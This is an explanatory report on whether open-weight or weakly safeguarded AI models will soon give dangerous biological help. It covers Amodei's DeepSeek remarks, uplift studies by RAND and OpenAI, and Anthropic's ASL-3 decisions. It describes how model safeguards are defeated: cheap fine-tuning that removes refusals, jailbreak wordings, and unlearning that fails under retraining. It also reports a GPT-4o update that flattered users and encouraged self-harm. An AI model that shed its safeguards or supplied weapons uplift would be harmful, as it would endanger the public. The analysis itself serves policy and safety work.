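# Whether open-weight or weakly safeguarded AI models will soon provide dangerous biological information

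## Open weights, safeguards and uplift

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes much of published biology, a small part of which could help someone spread disease deliberately. Developers therefore usually train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and close accounts. These protections vary widely between developers and weaken sharply when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in February 2025 that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had no blocks against providing rare information about bioweapons, though he did not think models at the time were dangerous in this way.

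Specialists disagree about whether open-weight or weakly safeguarded models will soon give real help to someone planning a biological attack. The evidence comes from several kinds of tests that measure different things.

### What publishing the weights changes

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. Beam, which Reflection AI released in November 2026, has about 501 billion weights, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model has its weights posted online by its developer, so anyone can download, run and change it. "Open source" is a stricter term that also requires the training data and code, as Lambert explains in *Open Language Models* (2026). Most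 of the capable open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, which Hedlin lists in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor what people do with copies on their own computers. It has no logs to search and no accounts to suspend. It also can't undo the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model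 down, which stops many casual users, but copies already downloaded keep working.

Open weights also let users remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model a minority language or a style of legal drafting, but it can also remove refusals or add abilities that the original lacked. Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, treats this as central to the biosecurity problem. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Many users would lack the skill or interest to do this themselves, but they can use an altered copy if someone else has shared one.

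The same properties also bring benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, sets out both the benefits and the risks. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries build on that work without repeating it. Outside researchers can examine the model directly for flaws, and users can keep sensitive data on their own devices. A hospital that runs a model locally, for example, does not have to send patient notes to another company, and nobody outside sees what it asks. An attacker can use a model unmonitored for the same reason, so a rule that prevented this would tend to remove the hospital's privacy too.

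The US telecommunications agency NTIA added in a 2024 report that open models spread control of the market beyond a few large developers. Industry is divided over open weights. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that those three companies and 22 other signatories had signed an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI, which has itself published open-weight models, did not sign, and neither did Anthropic or Google. Some people who are very worried about AI also see a case for openness. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights speed up safety research and public awareness, and that this could reduce the still larger danger of people losing control of very powerful systems.

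How soon open-weight models could provide dangerous biological information depends partly on the open-closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. In 2025 several leading developers added safeguards to new closed models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Open-weight models that later reach the same level would lack most of those safeguards. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent general benchmarks, and Casper and colleagues put it at 6 to 12 months. Hedlin cites a British government estimate from July 2026 of four to seven months for cyber skills. None of these estimates is specific to biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

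### Safeguards before and after publication

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts safeguards by whether they are in the model itself, in the software around it, or in the company's procedures for releasing it and admitting users. Where a safeguard is located largely determines whether it remains once the model's weights are published.

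| Safeguard | What it does | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the finished model to decline dangerous requests | Comes with the download, but further training can undo it |
| Filtering of training data | Keeps dangerous material out before the model learns it | Survives best, though a user can try to teach the material back or supply it with the question |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to suppress a body of knowledge | Survives poorly, because current methods give way to modest retraining |
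| Input and output filters | Check questions and answers with separate software | Anyone who runs the model can leave them out |
| Monitoring, identity checks and bans | Let a provider spot misuse and refuse service | Work only where a company hosts the model for others |
| Correction or withdrawal | Lets a developer repair or remove a faulty model | Slows new downloads and leaves old copies alone |
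| Testing and staged release | Look for dangerous abilities while access is still limited | Must happen beforehand |

Safeguards built into a model's weights are weak to varying degrees. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods for making a model resist tampering within minutes. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal burdensome. That still helps against people with little money or expertise, and a filter shipped with an open-weight model will still prevent accidents among users who leave it on. Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor and block use much as the developer of a closed model does.

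An open-weight model can refuse harmful requests by default when it is released. In Reflection AI's own tests, the open-weight model Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over several categories of harm, and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The compliance rate matters because a model that refused every question about biology would refuse all the harmful ones but be useless to a biologist. Both figures describe Beam as released, not after someone has retrained it.

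A closed model can also be weakly safeguarded. Its developer may have trained it to refuse very little, or users may find wordings that get past its refusals. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they conclude that attackers still succeed at a high rate even though defences have improved. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change a closed model in limited ways. Theft of the weights would remove all the remaining protections at once. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but doubted that current security would hold against the best-equipped attackers. Unless the weights are stolen, the developer of a closed model can still notice an attack and change the service the same day.

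### Knowing, telling and helping

Public debate about AI and bioweapons tends to conflate three questions: whether a model contains dangerous information, whether it will provide that information to a user who asks, and whether having the information changes what the user can do. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) review the field along much the same lines in *BioTIER*, which covers a test of model refusals from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and find separate kinds of test for each question.

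Knowledge tests give a model questions with known answers, often multiple-choice, and compare its score with that of human experts. Other tests go beyond recall and require the model to interpret a figure or find the fault in an experiment. Refusal tests record whether the model gives an answer, regardless of its quality. Uplift studies compare how well people do at a task with a model and how well others do without one.

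How much a model knows, how often it refuses, and how much its answers help a user are separate questions, and a result on one is little evidence about the others. A model may know a great deal and still refuse nearly every request. If a model answers every request but gets most of the answers wrong, its low refusal rate (the share of requests it declines) reflects its developer's priorities more than the danger it poses. Even a correct answer may be of no use to a reader who cannot act on it. Refusals also matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because if a determined user can remove them, the risk from that user depends on what the model knows and how much that knowledge helps.

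A chatbot adds little by repeating a fact that appears in every textbook. Rare and tacit knowledge are more worrying. Rare knowledge is hard to find by web search or held by few specialists. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Test designers do not always separate the two. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), "tacit knowledge" questions are those whose answers a person could get only by tracking down the relevant papers' authors or knowing people in the field, which is closer to rare knowledge. Its "troubleshooting" questions, whose answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure, are closer to hands-on skill. Even these questions put the skill into words, and a model can teach only the part that words or pictures can convey. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance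 on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with novices in a real laboratory, participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that demonstration may teach such skills better than text does.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have, usually the internet. Organisations use the word loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute uses it for help to people who intend harm. It also found that OpenAI rarely uses the term, and then means improvement from one version of a model to the next. Only a comparison between people with and without the model shows whether it helps them. The cleanest design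 is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns access to the model at random so that the two groups should otherwise be alike.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 people succeed at a task using only the internet, and 15 of another 100 succeed using the internet and a model. Uplift is 15% ÷ 10% = 1.5 as a ratio, and 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points as a difference. Both are correct, but they can give very different impressions. A rise from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 has the same ratio of 1.5 but a difference of only 0.01 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 55% has the same difference of 5 points but a ratio of only 1.1. The ratio measures how much a model changes one person's odds. Multiplying the difference by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes, which is closer to what a government needs to know.

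Chance also makes that 5-point difference uncertain. With 100 people in each group, its 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of about 14 points. A trial would need roughly 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size by the conventional standard, and about 1,160 by the stricter standard that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new causal claims. A small trial may therefore show no significant uplift even when there is a moderate one.

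People in the comparison group may also get help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, points out that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. If 20 of the 100 people in the internet group did so and gained the full benefit, the expected number of successes there would rise from 10 to 11, and the measured difference would shrink from 5 percentage points to 4. The choice of baseline also depends on the decision being made. Someone considering a new open-weight release may want to measure its marginal risk by comparing it with the models already available for download rather than with the internet alone.

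Researchers cannot legally or ethically test the harmful task, so they test harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and must then argue that the results apply to the real one.

### Information among other requirements

Causing biological harm requires materials, equipment, practical skill, time and intent as well as information. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts regard these other requirements as serious obstacles for novices, even where models now match specialists on tests of knowledge.

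In another invented example, a person who intends harm has a 1 in 2 chance of finding adequate information, a 1 in 5 chance of getting the materials and a 1 in 10 chance of having the skill. If these chances are independent, the chance of meeting all three requirements is 1 in 100. A model that only supplied information could raise this to at most 2 in 100. If it also coached the person through mistakes and so doubled the chance of adequate skill, the figure would be 4 in 100. Much of the disagreement about uplift concerns this coaching effect, and whether it helps people with no training or mainly saves time for those who already have some.

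## Amodei's warning about DeepSeek, February 2025

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025 when it released R1, an open-weight model close in ability to the best American models. About two weeks later, Schneider (2025) interviewed Dario Amodei for *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast. They mostly discussed American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Near the end, Schneider asked whether Amodei had anything to say to DeepSeek, and Amodei gave the warning as part of his answer.

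In the ChinaTalk transcript, Amodei said that one of Anthropic's national security tests checks whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did about the worst of any model Anthropic had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". He added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way", but said that AI was improving exponentially and that "later this year, perhaps next year, they might be". He also called DeepSeek's staff talented engineers and urged them to take the risks of AI seriously.

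Amodei left out most of what an outsider would need to check his claim. He spoke only of "the DeepSeek models", although the interview touched on both V3, DeepSeek's base model, and R1, which the company built on top of it. He gave no scores, no number of questions and no list of the models that had done better. He also did not say whether Anthropic had run the weights itself or used DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek could have added filters. Anthropic had good reason to keep the questions secret, since they could point an attacker towards useful topics, but publishing scores carries much less risk. Most importantly, he did not say whether anyone had checked that the answers were right.

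### Ability and willingness

Amodei's two claims are compatible, because "no blocks" refers to how seldom a model refuses and "not literally dangerous" to how much its answers would help someone do harm. He described the test as measuring whether a model can generate rare information, which is an ability, but the only result he reported was about refusals.

| | Usually refuses | Seldom refuses |
|---|---|---|
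| **Answers would give little help** | Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released later that month | DeepSeek's model, on Amodei's account |
| **Answers would give serious help** | What Anthropic wanted its later models to be | What Amodei feared for late 2025 or 2026 |

The serious danger is in the bottom right. A developer can get there by making each new model more capable without adding safeguards, which was Amodei's worry about DeepSeek. Users can also get there by removing the safeguards from a capable model, so once the weights are public, the two columns are nearly the same for a determined user. Refusals in R1 would have deterred casual users and people using DeepSeek's own app, but not someone willing to look for an altered copy.

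Closed models can have fewer safeguards than their developers advertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported on a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had introduced filters against bioweapons help in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic could at least switch the filters on once it noticed.

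In the interview, Amodei cared little about whether DeepSeek had published its weights and much more about how powerful a model is. He did not want China to get a very powerful model, whether by theft or public release, and a weak model did not concern him either way. He said the difference between open and closed models is, from a security perspective, "for some intents and purposes, overblown". He thought open-weight models were fine up to a certain scale.

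This fits his account of DeepSeek's test result, in which the model was open and unguarded but too weak to be dangerous. Openness may still matter in more capable models. Anthropic's own case for releasing its strongest models depends on filters and monitoring that a developer loses when it publishes the weights. Amodei's phrase "some certain scale" is consistent with this, though he did not say where the limit lies.

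### Why put safeguards on a harmless model?

If DeepSeek's model could not help an attacker, refusals would not have prevented any attacks in February 2025. Amodei still wanted DeepSeek to take safety seriously, and a developer might add safeguards early for several reasons.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections without knowing whether the model required them. It said this let it develop and test them "before we needed them". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main protection, a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Before launch, Anthropic placed the classifiers around the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them, and paid outsiders to report ways to evade them. This and other testing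 found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, or ways of wording requests that get past a model's defences, which Anthropic then addressed. It also reduced the number of harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. A developer that waited until it had a dangerous model would have to do all this with the model already in use.

That argument applies better to DeepSeek's next model than to the one Anthropic tested. It also applies only partly to open-weight models, because anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers. Developers of these models could still test them carefully before release and remove dangerous material from the training data.

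Developers can also misjudge a model's capabilities. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that assessing whether a model has reached a threshold of concern takes longer as the model gets closer to it, and the company was still evaluating Opus 4 on the day of its release. It could release the model before finishing that assessment because it could tighten or relax the safeguards at any time. A developer of an open-weight model has to judge correctly before publication. Even a correct judgement can go out of date, since users can later connect the model to better search tools, give it scientific papers to read or train it further on biology. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would do little to stop users who retrain it.

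One objection is that the missing refusals in DeepSeek's model add almost no risk. The model was weak in early 2025, its weights have not changed, and anyone looking for biological help in late 2026 would choose one of the much better models released since. Refusals and filters, however, would have had real costs. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that Anthropic's classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models.

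Safeguards also hinder scientists, because dangerous requests often resemble ordinary research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks questions about toxins would hinder such work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the blogger Zvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused the service to switch to a weaker model.

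The objection is right about the model Anthropic tested if Amodei judged its ability correctly. It is weaker as general advice to developers, because nobody can be sure in advance which release will be the first to give serious help. The value of early safeguards depends on how soon that release is likely to come, which Amodei had been forecasting since 2023.

### The forecast from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee about six months of research that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said that some steps in causing biological harm require specialist knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and he later used the same standard for the DeepSeek test. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, unless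 developers added safeguards, AI systems would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. He also warned that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if those became powerful enough.

In July 2023, Amodei gave a timeline of two to three years, which meant mid-2025 to mid-2026. In February 2025 he said "later this year, perhaps next year", so the dates he predicted had hardly changed in a year and a half.

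Amodei called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation". Elsewhere in the testimony he set out the trends behind his view of AI progress. Developers were using 2 to 5 times as many chips each year to train a model, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply growth of between about 6 times (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times (5 × 2 × 2) a year, or between about 30 and 8,000 times over the two to three years of the forecast. Amodei did not give the senators a measure of how this growth in inputs turns into help with biology, and he described Anthropic's findings only at "a very coarse level of detail". The forecast was an informed judgement about a trend that outsiders could not have reproduced.

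### "Could not rule out"

Three months after the DeepSeek interview, Anthropic applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to the question. The policy sets capability thresholds at which the company has promised stronger safeguards, and it groups those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-2, a model has refusal training and basic protection against theft. ASL-3 adds the classifiers, further monitoring and much tighter security for the weights. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic education in science or engineering obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

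The rule also requires Anthropic to apply the stronger protections if it cannot show that a model is well below the threshold. That happened with Claude Opus 4. The company wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, but that "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the decision as a "precautionary and provisional action". In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* used a similar phrase, "could no longer confidently rule out", and placed the whole subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios".

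"Could not rule out" is a claim about the evidence, not a claim that the model is dangerous. It can become true because the model has improved or because the tests are no longer hard enough to show that the model is safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, summarises an experiment in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set its level of concern at 2.8 times. If the internet group's score is treated as exact, the margin of error puts the true ratio between about 2.0 and 3.0, so the trial could not establish whether it was above or below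 2.8. The group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points, which is at most about 2.1 times the internet group's score. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

Every participant who used Opus 4 made critical errors in the plan, although they made fewer than the internet group. Anthropic wrote in the February report that it had "significant uncertainty" about the real risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

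The same wording would put the developer of an open-weight model in a harder position. Anthropic could not rule out danger, so it released Opus 4 with added ASL-3 safeguards and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. A company about to publish weights has no equivalent option, because most of those protections would no longer work once others had downloaded the model. It would have to accept the uncertainty or delay the release.

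### Measured uplift in the 2026 essay

Amodei used stronger language in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January. He wrote that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed models might already be giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He believed models were now approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a bioweapon.

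Amodei does not identify the measurements. The planning trial is the most likely source, since its ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4 roughly match "doubling or tripling". If so, "likelihood of success" overstates the evidence, because the trial compared grades on written plans. A plan that earns 63% of the marks does not have a 63% chance of working. One with a critical error might have almost no chance, however good the rest is. Doubling the grade could therefore double the chance of success or raise it by much less.

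Anthropic had less evidence from real laboratories. In 2024 it ran a pilot with eight participants, some using Claude and others only the internet, and found no sign of uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. But with so few participants and fairly basic procedures, the pilot could have missed even a large effect. Larger laboratory trials with novices have since tested the question more directly.

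Amodei also explains in the essay why he thinks a chatbot could add something that a search engine cannot. His main concern is a model that guides an average person through a long process over weeks or months and helps when things go wrong, much as technical support helps someone who is bad with computers. Testing whether a model provides individual pieces of rare information, as the DeepSeek test apparently did, would not measure this kind of coaching. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections reflect the same concern, targeting extended help with a whole process rather than single facts that are already widely available.

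Even if a model is able and willing to help with a biological attack, people may not attempt one. Amodei considers this the best objection to his view, and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. People with the skill to carry out a biological attack usually have careers and a lot to lose, while the disturbed individuals who might want to carry one out mostly lack the skill and patience. AI could give the second group the skill. But many of them might still not have the patience for months of work, or might be put off because the attack could infect them too. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. He still regards the motives of violent people as "very flimsy protection", especially since organised terrorists have been willing to plan for years.

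### How the forecast has held up

Anthropic's wording grew firmer during 2026. In June the company wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having 'CB-1' capabilities". CB-1 is its newer name for roughly the same threshold, now limited to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states in its summary that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". The detailed section is more cautious. In it, Anthropic finds it difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. It considers the remaining risk, with safeguards in place, "low, but still not negligible".

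According to WDBO, Anthropic said in the same month that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This is consistent with the decision about Opus 4, because ASL-3 was about people with only a basic technical education, who can learn a lot from a model that is of little use to an expert.

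Anthropic at first could not rule out the danger Amodei described, and now thinks it is probably present. That change came roughly when he said it might. This counts in favour of his forecast, but a prediction that something "might be" true is hard to get wrong, and Anthropic is judging its own chief executive's warning. Some of its judgements also rest on very few people. MCNAIR, an outside review of the September decision about the higher threshold for novel weapons, found that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Outside the company, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also argue, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that current models already raise the risk.

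All of these assessments concern Anthropic's closed models, but Amodei's warning was about DeepSeek. If open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind in biology, as they are on general tests, they would have matched Opus 4 between November 2025 and May 2026, with the abilities that led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3 but few of the protections. Later open-weight models, including the Kimi models of 2026, are therefore a better test of the warning than the DeepSeek model that prompted it.

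### Export controls and commercial interest

Amodei stood to gain from his claim that DeepSeek's model was the least safe Anthropic had tested, because it helped both the policy he wanted and his business. He used the interview to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, and called for a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia could still export there. DeepSeek was also a new competitor, and he said it might now belong among the handful of companies able to train leading models.

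Nvidia has made a broader accusation of this kind, though not about the DeepSeek test. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported in August 2025 that an Nvidia spokesperson had criticised Amodei's support for regulation as "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning an attempt to use regulation to hold back competitors. Nvidia has its own interests in the matter, since it makes the chips that export controls restrict. Amodei called the claim that he wants to control the whole industry an "outrageous lie". Anthropic replied that he has argued for a national transparency standard that would bind all developers, including Anthropic.

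Some evidence suggests Amodei was sincere. He had given the Senate much the same warning in 2023, long before DeepSeek was a serious rival. In the interview he volunteered that current models weren't dangerous, which weakened his case, and he said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He also considers open weights mostly a distraction, which would be an odd view for someone campaigning against open models in particular.

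The test result was a weak argument for export controls, because fewer chips would slow the growth of DeepSeek's abilities but would not make its models refuse more requests. Amodei instead argued for controls on the grounds that if the US were two years ahead, its companies could spend perhaps six months of that lead making their own systems safe.

Amodei's motives make it reasonable to ask for more than his word, though they don't show whether the result was accurate. He set a high standard for evidence himself in the same interview, when he told people who want to pause AI development that their "number one task" should be to produce compelling evidence of danger. Anthropic could have partly met that standard for DeepSeek by publishing refusal rates without the questions. SecureBio and other outside groups have since measured refusals themselves.

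## RAND's two reports and the dispute over public information

Amodei judged DeepSeek's model by whether it would produce information that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. But language models learn most of their biology from published sources, and critics of the bioweapons warnings argue that a model adds little danger by repeating what is already online. An uplift study can test this argument if it includes a comparison group with only the internet. The first studies had no such group. RAND included one in a 2024 report and found that chatbots made no clear difference. A paper RAND published in 2025 had no internet-only group and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

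### An open-weight model with its refusals removed

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at MIT with 17 people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants posed as openly malicious users and spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain the virus behind a historical pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that was unlikely to cause another severe pandemic because people now have considerable immunity to it. Participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B, then the largest model with open weights. One version still refused harmful requests. Outside developers had fine-tuned the other to answer everything, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers.

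The original version refused almost all openly malicious requests, while the altered one tried to answer nearly all of them. The researchers then compared the conversations with a private checklist of the key information for several routes to the virus. No participant collected all the information for any route, though one came very close. When the researchers questioned the altered model themselves, they could obtain every item that participants had missed. The model also invented facts and citations, which wasted a lot of participants' time.

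Removing the refusals cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million for the computing used to train the original model. The extra training on virology papers cost about $20 and made no appreciable difference. The study is good evidence that anyone can cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model, but much weaker evidence that doing so helps an attacker, because participants could also search the web and there was no web-only group for comparison.

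Gopal and colleagues replied that they did not claim models provide information "that is otherwise unattainable". They argued that a model helps people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible and explains technical material to non-experts. They worried mainly about later models. If those contained much more biological knowledge, they argued, even perfect refusals would not protect the public once the weights were publicly available. They proposed making developers who publish weights, or fail to keep them secure, liable for catastrophes above a set level of damage, and requiring them to carry insurance, as nuclear power plants must.

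Critics thought the evidence was too weak to justify these demands. The essay *Propaganda or Science* proposes that any case for restricting open models should show that the models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a bioweapon. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made a similar point about seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. They found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of open models compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search.

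### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, added the missing comparison with teams that had only the internet. They formed 12 teams of three researchers, who role-played malicious groups planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to language models. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023.

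Four biology experts and four security experts graded the written plans on a scale from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. They discussed their reasons for the highest and lowest marks, then graded again. RAND combined the biological and operational marks by taking their geometric mean, so that a plan weak in either respect would score badly. One team earned 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

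| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, so if the chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. But even a gain of 0.8 would have raised the average only to about 4.3, and a 4 on RAND's scale means a plan with multiple flaws. The chatbots may have helped somewhat, but they probably did not make poor plans workable.

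Refusals could have hidden information the models were able to provide. Model A declined many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Model B discussed attacks more readily, yet its teams scored lower, perhaps partly because they had to check its answers. RAND also added a team skilled at getting past refusals, which earned the highest score, 5.24. Only four experts graded that team's plan, and it did not go through the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND credited the team's biology score more to diligent reading of the academic literature than to the chatbot.

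Two other teams, which had chatbots but little experience with either biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest scores of all 15 teams. RAND had no comparable team with only internet access, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots helped these beginners. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan a biological attack, but said they had not measured how far short the models fell. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND overstated this finding when it announced that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". The exercise covered only planning, and the teams did no laboratory work.

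### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI published a larger study on individuals in the same month as RAND's report. The study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone worked on five research tasks, typically for about three hours in total. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

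Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI suspected that the length of model-written text partly explained these gains. GPT-4 did not save participants time or make the tasks feel easier.

None of these gains was statistically significant, but that depended on a correction for the number of comparisons. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests where no real effects exist, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to meet a 0.25% threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that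 measure and so made no correction. Walsh reported that critics objected to the correction for this reason.

The critics are right if OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main measure in advance, because that one test would then not have needed correction. If OpenAI picked the measure after seeing the results, that would be a reason to keep the correction. OpenAI itself warned that in a test meant to give early warning, missing a real danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. The result is best read as weak evidence that GPT-4 modestly improved written answers.

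The experts may have gained more than the students because they asked better questions or because their model refused less. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts' version is more like an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

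OpenAI's researchers also found dangerous material online more easily than they had expected. Because bioterrorism has remained rare anyway, the company inferred that laboratory access and expertise are probably the bigger obstacles. RAND made a similar argument from a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon. But such attacks may also be rare because few people have wanted to carry them out, as Amodei pointed out in his 2026 essay.

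### RAND's 2025 paper

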